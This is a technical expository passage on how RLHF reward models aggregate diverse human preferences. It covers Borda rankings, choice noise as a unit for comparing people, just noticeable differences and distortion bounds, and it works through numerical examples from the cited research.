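Shirali and colleagues analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their conclusions also apply to the standard reward model because DPO uses the same loss.

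Developers often get the responses from a language model, which may phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues explain that such near-copies can change the rewards of other responses. In 2025, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed correcting for this by giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though somebody still has to decide which responses count as close.

Noise in people's choices also affects the ranking. If developers sample all three responses equally often, response 1 comes first. If we double the noise without changing anyone's utilities, response 2 comes first, which in this case is the response with the higher average utility. Group B likes response 2 much more than response 3, but at the original noise level it picks response 2 in 99% of comparisons between the two, so its choices barely reflect the size of the gap. With twice the noise, responses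 1 and 2 both beat response 3 about 55% of the time, and response 2's small lead over response 1 decides the order.

Another of their examples is about summary length. One-third of people give a long summary 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third give 0, 1 and 4, in the same order, and the rest give 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Medium summaries still have the highest Borda score, although no group strongly favours them.

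They beat each of the others just 50.3% of the time, and their fitted reward is only 0.013 higher. The policy would hardly favour them unless the KL penalty were very weak. But if people always chose the summary they preferred, the medium one would win two-thirds of its comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", while Halpern and colleagues note that it can also mean choosing a compromise that no group strongly objects to. If we can compare people's levels of utility, max-min also picks the medium summary, because it is the only one that leaves nobody at zero. So choosing the medium summary is a mistake only if we wanted the highest average utility.

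Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effects in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They inferred rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from how often each group gave each answer. The third answer had the highest Borda score, although every group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the Borda winner.

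The researchers report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys, so the effects do not depend on invented utilities. But they chose this question themselves, and people's plans for their own next car are quite different from their views about what an AI model should tell everyone.

### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. P(y ≻ z) then becomes 1 if most annotators prefer y, and 0 if most prefer z. The right-hand side of the win-rate equation becomes the share of alternatives that y beats by majority. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many of these majority contests they win.

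*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if one response beats every other by majority, this method always gives it the highest reward. Response 2 in the first example above does this, so it would come first regardless of response 3's share. But the method ignores the size of each majority, so 51% counts the same as 99%.

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF already works this way, because most comparisons have only one label, and that this helps explain its success. But a single label may not match the majority preference in the population. If 70% of people prefer y to z, there is a 30% chance that the only label favours z. A reward model that learns from many similar pairs will average over these labels, which recovers the 70% and, with enough data, the Borda ranking.

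### People with more at stake

In some of the examples above, the responses are nearly tied, so picking the wrong one does little harm. The harm can be much greater when a minority has more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer students badly.

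*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a numerical example of this problem. People choose between a new option and an existing one worth 0 to everyone. The new option is worth 1 to 70% of people and −3 to the other 30%, so its average utility is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who gains 1 picks the new option 73% of the time, and a person who loses 3 picks it 5% of the time. Overall, people pick it with probability

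0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

The fitted reward is ln(0.526/0.474), or about 0.10, so the option with negative average utility gets the higher reward. If the two options start out equally likely, the trained policy picks the new one 74% of the time when τ is 0.1 and more than 99.99% of the time when τ is 0.01.

The minority's loss is three times the majority's gain, but it moves the minority's choices only about twice as far from even odds, 45 percentage points compared with 23 for the majority. No loss, however large, could move them more than 50 points. If the minority lost 300 instead of 3, average utility would be −89.3, but the fitted reward would still be positive, at 0.05.

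Aouad and colleagues also derive a more general result for linear utilities, where person i's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θᵢ. Let X be the difference in features between the two responses in a comparison. When we fit a linear reward, the best weights satisfy

E[σ(X·θ_fit) X] = average over people of E[σ(X·θᵢ) X]

Suppose X follows a normal distribution centred on zero. A standard identity, Stein's lemma, then says that E[σ(X·θ) X] equals the covariance matrix of X times E[σ′(X·θ)] θ. The covariance matrix cancels, which leaves

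θ_fit ∝ average over people of vᵢθᵢ, with vᵢ = E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the chance that person i picks the first response in a pair, so pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance of their choice. It is 0.25 for someone equally likely to pick either response, and about 0.05 for someone who picks one of them 95% of the time. People with the strongest preferences therefore get the smallest weights.

People with extremely strong preferences still influence the fit, so Aouad and colleagues go too far in concluding that it ignores them. As someone's preferences get stronger, vᵢ shrinks only about as fast as θᵢ grows, so the product vᵢθᵢ levels off instead of falling to zero. If one person's utility differences have a standard deviation of 1 and another person's preferences are ten times as strong, the second person pulls the fit about 1.9 times as hard as the first. However strong the second person's preferences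 were, they would never pull twice as hard. To maximise average utility, the person with preferences ten times as strong should pull ten times as hard.

A cap like this has some appeal because it stops a few people with intense preferences from deciding everything. It is also hard to tell when the cap does harm. In the example, the 30% might lose only 1 but have three times the choice precision of everyone else. Their choices would look the same as before, but average utility would be +0.4 and the fit would favour the right option.

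### When the model cannot score responses freely

So far we have assumed that the reward model can give each response any score. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. As a result, the fitted model can violate even the Pareto condition, which an unrestricted fit always meets.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved this for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. We can see it happen by giving Ann, Ben and Cem a fourth response, x′, which is almost the same as x. Suppose responses have two features, which we measure relative to x:

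| | Length | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| z | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 1 |
| x | 0 | 0 |
| x′ | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Ann gives length a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0, while Ben and Cem give length 1 and warmth 2. All three rank x, y and z as before and prefer x′ to x, Ann because it is shorter and Ben and Cem because it is warmer. The reward model that best fits their pooled comparisons gives length a weight of 0.33 and warmth 0.21, so it scores x′ 0.001 lower than x.

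Because x and x′ are so similar, ranking them the wrong way adds almost nothing to the loss. Shifting weight from length to warmth would fix the mistake but worsen the fit on pairs of very different responses. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. When people disagree, large weights raise the loss, so the fit uses its limited weight on pairs that are common or far apart.

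The fit also goes against the majority here, since Ben and Cem agree on a complete ranking that a linear reward could have produced. Ge and colleagues show that both failures can occur with a wide range of convex losses, including the logistic loss. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that one weight vector in this proof is wrong, but it is easy to correct.

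In our example everyone is worse off with x than with x′, but only by 0.01. The proofs also rely on nearly identical responses, so we can infer little from them about how much people would lose in practice.

Developers often train a reward model's features along with its final layer, so Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model, which keeps the features fixed, as an "analytically convenient special case". But unanimity can also fail for more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on the parameters, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more.

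Each failure needs a carefully arranged set of responses, and these sets get larger as the rewards get more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, the proof uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. Every fixed class of this kind fails on some dataset, but a large reward model might rarely fail on ordinary data.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear reward reverses majority preferences in real rankings. Their data come from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. Five people ranked four statements on each question. In samples of 500 questions, a linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Some of the non-unanimous reversals might also have happened with an unrestricted reward, because Borda scores can go against a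 majority.

The researchers then tried a method that lets each response's score deviate from the linear formula during fitting and penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. Using only the linear part after fitting, they cut the two rates to 0.4% and 1.7%. But they counted reversals among the same comparisons they used for fitting, so it is unclear how well either method would rank new responses.

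Developers could also change which comparisons they collect. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimity if the feature differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, though it can still go against majorities. They mainly have in mind training in which a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace annotators, where unanimity is more likely than among many people.

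Richer features do not remove disagreement. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. To match these choices, the reward would have to fall by ln 2 from A to B, again from B to C, and again from C back to A, which is impossible. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that coarse features can hide such a cycle by giving two of the responses the same score, while richer features expose it. In their experiments, the overall fit was often best with an intermediate number of features.

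If the richer features include all the information in the coarser ones, a flexible enough model can reproduce any scores that the coarser features allow, so its best possible fit is at least as good. The worse fits with many features probably reflect limited data or imperfect training, so they are not a reason to prefer coarse features in principle. As the features and the model become richer, unanimity failures should become rarer and the fit should get closer to the Borda ranking.

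### What the fit treats as comparable

A person's win rate for y is the chance that they would choose y over a randomly sampled alternative. The Borda score of y is the average of everyone's win rates for y. An ideal standard reward model therefore follows the sum rule, with win rates in place of utilities. The sum needs a common unit, which here is a percentage point of win rate, and a point for Ann counts as much as a point for Ben.

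Pooled comparisons give us the average win rate, but we can't learn from them whether a percentage point of win rate is worth the same to different people. If differences in utility are small compared with the noise in people's choices, win rates are nearly proportional to utilities, and adding them is close to adding utilities measured in units of noise. If people choose almost without noise, each win counts the same however much is at stake, so adding win rates is closer to counting votes. That might satisfy someone who wants everyone to have equal influence, but it is a poor way to find the option with the greatest average benefit.

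The unit also depends on the alternatives. In the example with groups A and B, when response 1 replaces response 2, A gains 5 and B loses 6. In comparisons with response 3, the same change raises A's win rate by 83 percentage points and lowers B's by 72. Sampling response 3 more often therefore makes A's gain count for more relative to B's loss. Developers affect this weighting whenever they choose which responses to compare, even if they have no view about how to weigh A's interests against B's.

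## Averaging people's rewards with choice noise as the common unit

Developers can remove the influence of the sampled alternatives by learning a separate reward for each person, or for each group of similar people, and averaging these rewards. As a practical version, Shirali and colleagues propose training one reward model per group, averaging the models' scores in proportion to group size, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons before training the policy. Developers need to know which group each label came from, because anonymous comparisons do not determine the average, and they have to train and store several models.

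In the earlier example, a new option is worth 1 to 70% of people and −3 to the other 30%. The new option won under the pooled fit. Separate fits recover the rewards of 1 and −3, so the new option now loses, as it should. Separate fits also remove the cap on the influence of people with strong preferences.

Shirali and colleagues also show how to aim for the average without fitting separate rewards. Developers ask one member of each group about the same pair and keep the answers only if everyone agrees. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of a unanimous vote for x rather than y equal the sum of the groups' reward differences. For Ann, Ben and Cem, these differences are 5, −3 and −1, which sum to 1, so 73% of unanimous votes favour x. But the three would agree less than 2% of the time. The researchers prove that, with more than three groups, a loss that trains the policy directly can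 find the best policy for the average only if it discards every disagreement. Separate reward models can learn from all the labels.

### How noise becomes a unit

These calculations assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If we let choice precision β differ between people, person i prefers x to y with probability

σ(βᵢ × (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)))

The log odds of the choice are therefore βᵢ times the difference in utility. If we double Ann's utilities and halve her precision, every choice probability stays the same. So even with unlimited labels, we can learn her utilities only up to a positive factor and an added constant. If the factor can differ from person to person, people's utilities are on separate scales, and no rule meets the conditions for combining them.

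The standard Bradley-Terry model sets β to 1 for everyone, which leaves only the added constant unknown. One unit of reward is then the difference in utility at which a person chooses the better response 73% of the time. The model treats this difference as equally important for everyone, which makes it a common unit. The true β need not be 1, as long as it is the same for everyone, because a different shared value rescales all the rewards together.

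Suppose instead that Ann's true utilities are the same as before, but her precision is half that of Ben and Cem. Her fitted rewards are then half her utilities, the same change that earlier made the sum pick z instead of x. Ann's behaviour differs only slightly, since she would choose x over y 99.3% of the time with full precision and 92.4% with half precision. She would choose x ten times in a row with probability 94% with full precision and 45% with half, so ten labels could easily fail to distinguish the two precisions.

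Comparisons can reveal some mistakes in the model. If Ann picks x over y 73% of the time and y over z 73% of the time, the logistic formula predicts that she picks x over z 88% of the time. Developers can check this prediction, but they can't use choices to check whether her precision equals Ben's, because any difference in precision has the same effect on choices as a difference in how much the two people care.

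### Why the average, and not some other rule

Shirali and colleagues argue that, once we have everyone's rewards, we have little choice about how to combine them. They consider formulas that turn people's rewards for a response into one score, and they require the formula to rank responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. Their Proposition 3.1 states that, under some mild conditions, such a formula must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

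Adding one constant to all of Ann's rewards and another to all of Ben's doesn't change anyone's choices, so the ranking of two responses can depend only on each person's gain or loss between them. If two lists of gains and losses each produce a tie, their sum must also produce a tie. If the formula is also continuous, only a weighted sum meets these conditions. Max-min and Nash welfare fail because they depend on the levels of people's rewards, which the added constants change.

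The proposition as stated is slightly too strong, because the exponential of the sum gives the same ranking but is not affine. But the researchers' broader aim is for every consistent set of rewards to lead to the same policy. With a KL penalty, the policy depends on the size of the differences in score as well as their order, so the formula does have to be affine to achieve this.

We can read the proposition as a version of the common-unit theorem in which the invariance requirement comes from the data instead of from a view about what is meaningful. The counterpart of independence is that the formula may use only people's rewards for the response it is scoring. Borda scores give the same ranking for every consistent set of rewards, but they also use the other responses, so the proposition doesn't cover them. The proposition allows unequal and even negative weights. The Pareto condition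 rules out negative weights, and anonymity makes the weights equal, which leaves the average.

On this reading, the proposition also depends on equal precision. If each person's rewards could be multiplied by a different unknown factor, the average would fail the test, as it did when we halved Ann's rewards. The proof assumes the unit, so it cannot justify using noise as the unit.

### Just noticeable differences

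Long before reward models, economists considered a similar unit, the just noticeable difference (jnd). It is the smallest change that a person detects reliably, which psychologists usually take to mean 75% of the time. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth proposed that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". In 1952, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz suggested that each person can distinguish a limited number of levels of preference, and that a step from one level to the next should count the same for everyone.

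In the Bradley-Terry model, a person with precision β picks the better of two responses 75% of the time when the utilities differ by ln 3/β, or about 1.10/β. This difference is the person's just noticeable difference (jnd), so someone with twice the precision has half the jnd. A fitted reward is utility multiplied by β, which equals utility in jnds times 1.10, a factor that is the same for everyone. Developers who average fitted rewards therefore count everyone's jnds equally, as Edgeworth proposed.

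*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) derives this rule from a condition called Consistency. When only one person's share changes, Consistency requires society to prefer the change if that person does, and to be indifferent if that person can't tell the difference. Society also has a just-noticeable difference (jnd), so it ignores small enough changes in welfare.

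It follows that one jnd for Ann must count exactly as much as one jnd for Ben, since each is just enough for society to notice. This holds wherever the others start, so we can add up the steps. If Ann gains five jnds while Ben loses three and Cem loses one, welfare rises by one step. Welfare is therefore a sum of utilities, each weighted by the inverse of that person's jnd. Strictly, the theorem covers only changes of whole jnds, but finer thresholds can cover the changes in between.

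Argenziano and Gilboa argue that the rule fits common moral judgments. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from a parking space, while another driver may not, so the disabled driver should get the closer space. A hundred dollars also buys fewer noticeable improvements for a rich person than for a poor one.

They conclude that choices alone are enough to compare people's gains and losses, but the comparison also rests on a value judgment. We can learn from choices only how large each person's just-noticeable difference (jnd) is. Counting all jnds equally follows from Consistency, the requirement that society ignore whatever the individual can't notice. That requirement is a value judgment, though one that is easy to state and discuss. Without it, people could have different weights, and the rule would not even have to be a sum.

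The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had derived the same rule in 1975 from a different condition, that society should prefer one option to another if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. Ng calls the rule unweighted utilitarianism, while Argenziano and Gilboa call it weighted, but Ng points out that the only difference is whether we divide by the jnd before or after writing down the utilities.

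Ng also notes that Consistency is convincing only if people care only about their own share. This is a serious limit for a reward model that serves everyone, because when Ann, Ben and Cem all receive the same response, we can't change Ann's share and leave Ben's alone. Ng suggests holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their shares. With this change the theorem holds, but people's choices are still not enough. For example, if Ben chooses between two responses at random, he may value them equally, or one may be slightly worse for him without his noticing.

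### Careful annotators gain weight

Counting jnds equally can also produce results that few people would accept. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine dividing two bottles of wine between a connoisseur and a beginner. The connoisseur perceives many steps between the good bottle and the ordinary one, so the rule gives the connoisseur the good bottle. They reply that tastes develop, and that a rule that took the future into account would sometimes give the good wine to the beginner, who could then learn to enjoy it. This reply works only if the beginner has time to learn and would come to enjoy the wine.

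*Edgeworth’s exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes how Edgeworth's mathematical model of a person included that person's capacity for pleasure, which he accepted differs between people. But an annotator's precision can vary for reasons unrelated to pleasure. A programmer may see at once which of two functions is better, while a beginner has to guess, even though the beginner may need the better one more. The same annotator may read closely in the morning and skim in the afternoon. If an annotator's precision falls by half, their weight in the average also falls by half, even though the responses matter as much to them as before.

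*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) illustrates how much precision can vary between people. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known and the same for everyone. The slope linking this difference to the log odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. If we treated these log odds as rewards and averaged them, the most precise participant would count six times as much as the least precise. Judging a language model's answers is a different task, so the range among annotators could be narrower or wider.

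As an annotator approaches perfect consistency, the log odds of their choices grow without bound, and the average increasingly follows that person alone. In practice, limited data and penalties on large scores hold the rewards down, so they partly determine how much a very consistent person counts. Annotators could also deliberately gain influence by applying a simple rule every time, such as choosing the shorter response. The pooled reward model limits this kind of influence because no one's win rate can exceed 100%.

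### What labels can and cannot separate

Some reward models account for differences in annotators' precision. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply one shared reward by a factor that depends on facts about the annotator, such as age or education. The factor can be negative for someone who tends to pick the worse response. Doubling the reward and halving every factor would leave the predictions unchanged, so Liu, Lu and Sun fix part of the formula for the factor in advance, which lets them estimate how precise annotators are relative to each other.

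This works because the model assumes that everyone shares the same reward. Under that assumption, if Ann's log odds are twice Ben's on every pair, Ann is twice as precise. If people can want different things, Ann might instead care twice as much. The model is therefore useful for questions with a right answer, where careful annotators should get more weight, but we can't use it to determine whose interests are at stake in a disagreement about taste.

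Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, let both rewards and precision vary between groups of people with similar values. Each group has a temperature, and the model divides the group's reward differences by it before predicting a choice. This may help the model predict each group's choices accurately, which is the researchers' goal. But the labels depend only on the reward difference divided by the temperature, and different combinations of rewards and temperatures can give the same ratio. If developers averaged the rewards across groups, the result could depend on which combination the network's design and training happened to produce.

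Economists face the same problem when studying how consumers' tastes vary. In *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, Allen and Rehbeck (2020) show how to recover the spread of tastes from average choices, but their method requires an assumption about the scale and an assumption that tastes are independent of the other influences on choice.

A person's precision can also differ between pairs of responses. Xing distinguishes two reasons that choices can be close to 50–50: the responses may be nearly equal, or a large difference between them may be hard to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one response over the other are the difference in utility multiplied by the attention the pair receives, plus any tendency unrelated to utility, such as a habit of picking the first response.

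Uneven attention can even put a person's fitted ranking in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The annotator pays close attention when comparing B with C and picks B 88% of the time, but picks A only 60% of the time against B or C. The better response usually wins in each pair, but B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so a reward model fitted to all three pairs ranks B first.

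What we can learn from unlimited comparisons therefore depends on what we assume about precision:

| Assumption about each person's choices | What the choices determine | Informational basis |
|---|---|---|
| Precision is the same for everyone | utilities up to a shared factor and a personal constant | common unit |
| Precision differs between people but not between pairs | utilities up to a personal factor and constant | separate scales |
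| Precision also differs between pairs | the order of the responses | rankings only |
| Unknown habits also affect each pair | nothing about utility | none |

The last two rows follow from Xing's proof that many different utilities can explain the same choices if attention can vary freely. More labels do not help, because they only measure the product of attention and utility more accurately. Real attention does not vary completely freely, so developers may be able to rule out some of these explanations.

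They could also collect other data, such as response times. In the bar experiment, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing calculates that a response time gave 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for a single choice. Response times could help to separate close pairs from pairs with hidden differences. But to compare people, we would still need to know whether a second of hesitation means the same for Ann as for Ben.

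Developers could also mix in questions with known answers, measure each annotator's precision on them, and divide that person's other rewards by it. This correction works only if precision carries over from facts to taste, but someone who checks dates carefully may still choose carelessly between two styles of poem.

### Are these comparisons facts or value judgments?

Robbins argued that no observation can show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. He told a story about a Brahmin who rejected counting everyone's happiness equally, claiming that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins didn't agree, but he saw no scientific way to prove the man wrong. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical assumption.

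If Robbins is right, setting β to 1 for everyone is an ethical assumption too, and it isn't the only way to treat people equally. We could instead rescale each person's utilities so that their worst response scores 0 and their best scores 1. The totals for x, y and z would then be 1, 1.63 and 2, so z would win instead of x. Both methods treat the three people alike, and we can't tell from the labels which is fairer.

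One reply, from John Harsanyi in 1955, is that we constantly judge how other people feel by imagining ourselves in their place and allowing for differences in taste and upbringing. If two people are alike in everything we can observe, he argued, it is bad science to suppose a hidden difference between them. Comparisons between people are then factual claims that can be wrong, like other claims about minds. This argument supports equal treatment only after we allow for the differences we can observe. We can often see that one annotator is an expert or is rushing, so the argument doesn't support assuming from the start that all annotators are equally precise.

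Harsanyi also proved a theorem that gives another reason to add utilities. Karni and Weymark set out its conditions, which are that each person and society as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society respects unanimous preferences between lotteries. Under these conditions, society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The weights are positive under strong Pareto and unique if people's utilities can vary independently. A policy is such a lottery because it gives each response a probability.

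Lotteries let us measure strength of preference without relying on mistakes. Ann's utilities imply that she is indifferent between y for certain and a lottery with a 3/8 chance of x and a 5/8 chance of z. But this shows only that, for Ann, y lies 3/8 of the way from z to x. We could halve Ann's utilities and double her weight without changing anything in the theorem, so it implies that we should add people's utilities but not how to compare them. The weights have to come from somewhere else, such as the judgment of an impartial observer.

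In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) argues that what a person feels is a fact, even if nobody else can measure it. In Pearce's example, four of five children prefer an option that lets them choose 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child is fatally ill and will receive treatment only under the other option. If we knew only the rankings, we might follow the majority, but almost anyone who learned the details would choose the treatment. The example shows that we may not need an exact unit to make a confident choice, though it doesn't prove Robbins wrong, since he could say that our shared values explain the agreement.

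### When rough comparisons are enough

Sen's theory of partial comparability makes this idea precise. We can consider every set of weights for people's utilities that seems reasonable, instead of choosing one. One response is better than another if its weighted total is higher under every set. If the order depends on which set we use, we leave that pair unranked.

For Ann, Ben and Cem, suppose Ben's and Cem's units are comparable but we are unsure about Ann's. If one unit for Ann is worth w units for the others, the totals are

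- x: 9w + 3
- y: 4w + 7
- z: w + 9

Response x has the highest total if w is above 0.8, y if w is between 2/3 and 0.8, and z if w is below 2/3. If we know only that w lies between 0.9 and 1.1, we can rank x first, y second and z third. If w lies between 0.77 and 1, both x and y beat z, but we can't say whether x or y is better. If w could be any positive number, we couldn't rank any pair, because Ann disagrees with the other two about every pair. Narrower bounds let us rank more pairs, and knowing w exactly gives the ordinary sum.

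We can also express these bounds in terms of precision. Suppose the numbers in the table are fitted rewards, and Ann's precision is k times that of Ben and Cem. Her true utilities, in their units, are her rewards divided by k, so w is 1/k. Option x has the highest average reward, and it is the best choice if k is below 1.25. If k is between 1.25 and 1.5, y is best, and if k is higher, z is best. If precision varied as much among annotators as it did in the bar experiment, we could not tell which option is best without measuring precision. When the totals are further apart, as with Pearce's children, even a sixfold difference in precision might not change which option is best.

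Developers may still have to choose between two responses when the bounds don't determine which is better. If w lies between 0.6 and 1, for example, any of the three responses could be best. But in Ben's and Cem's units, the total for y is never more than 1 below the highest, while x can fall short by up to 1.2 and z by up to 2. Someone who wanted to avoid a large mistake could reasonably choose y, even though it is best only for a narrow range of weights.

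## Estimating average welfare from anonymous comparisons

Developers often don't know which comparisons came from the same person or group, so they can't learn a separate reward for each and average them. According to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), current practice extracts only about one bit of information per person. Average utility has a clear meaning if everyone's utilities are in a common unit and everyone has the same choice precision. Even then, unlimited anonymous comparisons may not show which response has the higher average.

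### Two populations with the same win rates

Imagine two populations of three people each, who choose between responses x and y according to the Bradley-Terry model with a precision of 1:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1: gain from x over y | 2.20 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0.17 |
| Population 1: chance of picking x | 90% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Population 2: gain from x over y | −2.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.17 |
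| Population 2: chance of picking x | 10% | 70% | 70% | 50% |

In both populations, a random person picks x half the time. If that win rate is all developers have, any method must treat the two populations alike, although x is better on average in the first and y in the second. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of that 50% more accurate.

This happens because the curved logistic function gives large stakes too little weight. If the chance of picking x rose linearly with the gain, the average chance would depend only on the average gain. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) cites a simpler voting model from 2011 that is linear in this way. Each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility to them, so the option's share of the votes is an unbiased estimate of its average utility.

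Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always correctly rank responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Their theorem covers people who always choose the response they prefer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to Bradley-Terry choices. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous link between utilities and choices, and showed that it holds with as few as two responses and two types of people.

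### How much average utility a method can lose

A method that sometimes has to guess may deliver less average utility than the best achievable. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure how much less by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

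In their model, each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same precision β. Developers receive unlimited comparisons, but only one from each person. With many possible responses, no method can then guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.00 when β is 10.

An example shows where the 2.53 comes from. Suppose response a is worth 1 to 19.9% of people and nothing to everyone else. Every other response is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80.1% and nothing to the first group. When β is 5, the first group picks a over any alternative 99.3% of the time and the second group picks it 37.8% of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons. The other responses tie with each other because each person values them equally.

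Every comparison is now a coin flip, so nothing in the data distinguishes a from the other responses. If there are hundreds of responses, no method can reliably find it. But a's average utility is 0.199, which is 2.48 times the others' 0.080. If we shrink the 0.1 towards zero, and the minority along with it, the ratio rises to 2.53.

The formula compares two slopes of the logistic curve. When β is 5, the chance of picking the better response rises by 1.25 per unit of utility for tiny differences, but by only 0.49 per unit over the full range from 0 to 1. The ratio of the two slopes is about 2.53. The majority's small preferences fall on the steep part of the curve, while the minority's large one extends into the flat part.

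Noise in people's choices therefore helps, because when β is low the curve is almost straight and a method can get close to the best average. If people chose without any noise, the Borda rule's distortion would be unbounded. To estimate a realistic β, Gölz and colleagues suppose that someone picks their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. This gives a β of about 4.6 and a distortion bound of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

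Nash learning, which trains a policy on win rates without first turning them into scores, achieves this bound exactly. Standard training has higher distortion. Without a KL penalty, it always chooses the Borda winner, and its distortion is between 3.48 and 6.42 when β is 5, according to the researchers' formulas. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum, and could be as high as β²/4.

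### When the policy must stay near a reference model

The KL penalty can make the loss much larger. To study it, Gölz and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, and compare the result with the best policy within the same limit. We can adapt their example to a β of 5:

| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
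| 2.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

Response c is clearly the best, but suppose the reference model almost never produces it and gives a and b equally often. If the limit lets the policy switch freely between a and b but stops it from giving c often, the policy does best by giving a nearly every time.

Suppose that 99.6% of the responses developers sample for comparison are c. Against c, response b wins 3.1% of the time and response a wins 3.0%, because the small minority that loves b adds slightly more wins than the majority's mild liking for a. Head to head, a beats b 71% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to affect the fit. The reward model therefore ranks b above a, and the trained policy delivers average welfare of about 0.025 instead of 0.195, a factor of 7.8 lower. With a β of 10 and a much smaller minority, the same construction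 lowers average welfare by a factor of 220. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case factor grows exponentially with β.

The example depends on nearly every comparison including a response that the reference model hardly ever gives. The paper does not establish how badly standard training can perform when developers sample responses from the reference model itself.

They also show that the loss has no upper limit, even for a fixed β, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. This matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with a Bradley-Terry fit to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. These are all worst cases, so we can infer little from them about typical training. Halpern and colleagues' survey cites a follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab, whose title describes RLHF as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

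### What the bounds assume about comparing people

Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 caps how much anyone can gain or lose. In the earlier example where 30% of people lose from a new option, standard training would choose that option however large their loss was. A finite bound is possible only because the model excludes arbitrarily large losses.

The range also gives everyone the same meaningful zero. If we add 1 to everyone's utilities in the coin-flip example, nobody's choices, gains or losses change. But response a then averages 1.199 and the others 1.080, so the ratio between them falls from 2.48 to 1.11. Measuring distortion therefore requires a common ratio scale, while a common unit is enough to show that a has the higher average.

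The shared β matters even more. Suppose a is worth only 0.1 to the minority, but their precision β is 50 instead of 5. All the choices stay the same, but a now averages 0.02 and the other responses 0.08, so a is the worst response instead of the best. The theorems show how much harm anonymity can do once we have settled how to compare people, and that comparison comes from the model's assumptions.

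### The sign estimator

Another approach is to assume something about how preferences vary. Aouad and colleagues assume that preferences vary symmetrically around the average. If one person gains more than average from getting x instead of y, someone else gains less than average by the same amount. Economists often assume that tastes follow a normal distribution, which has this property.

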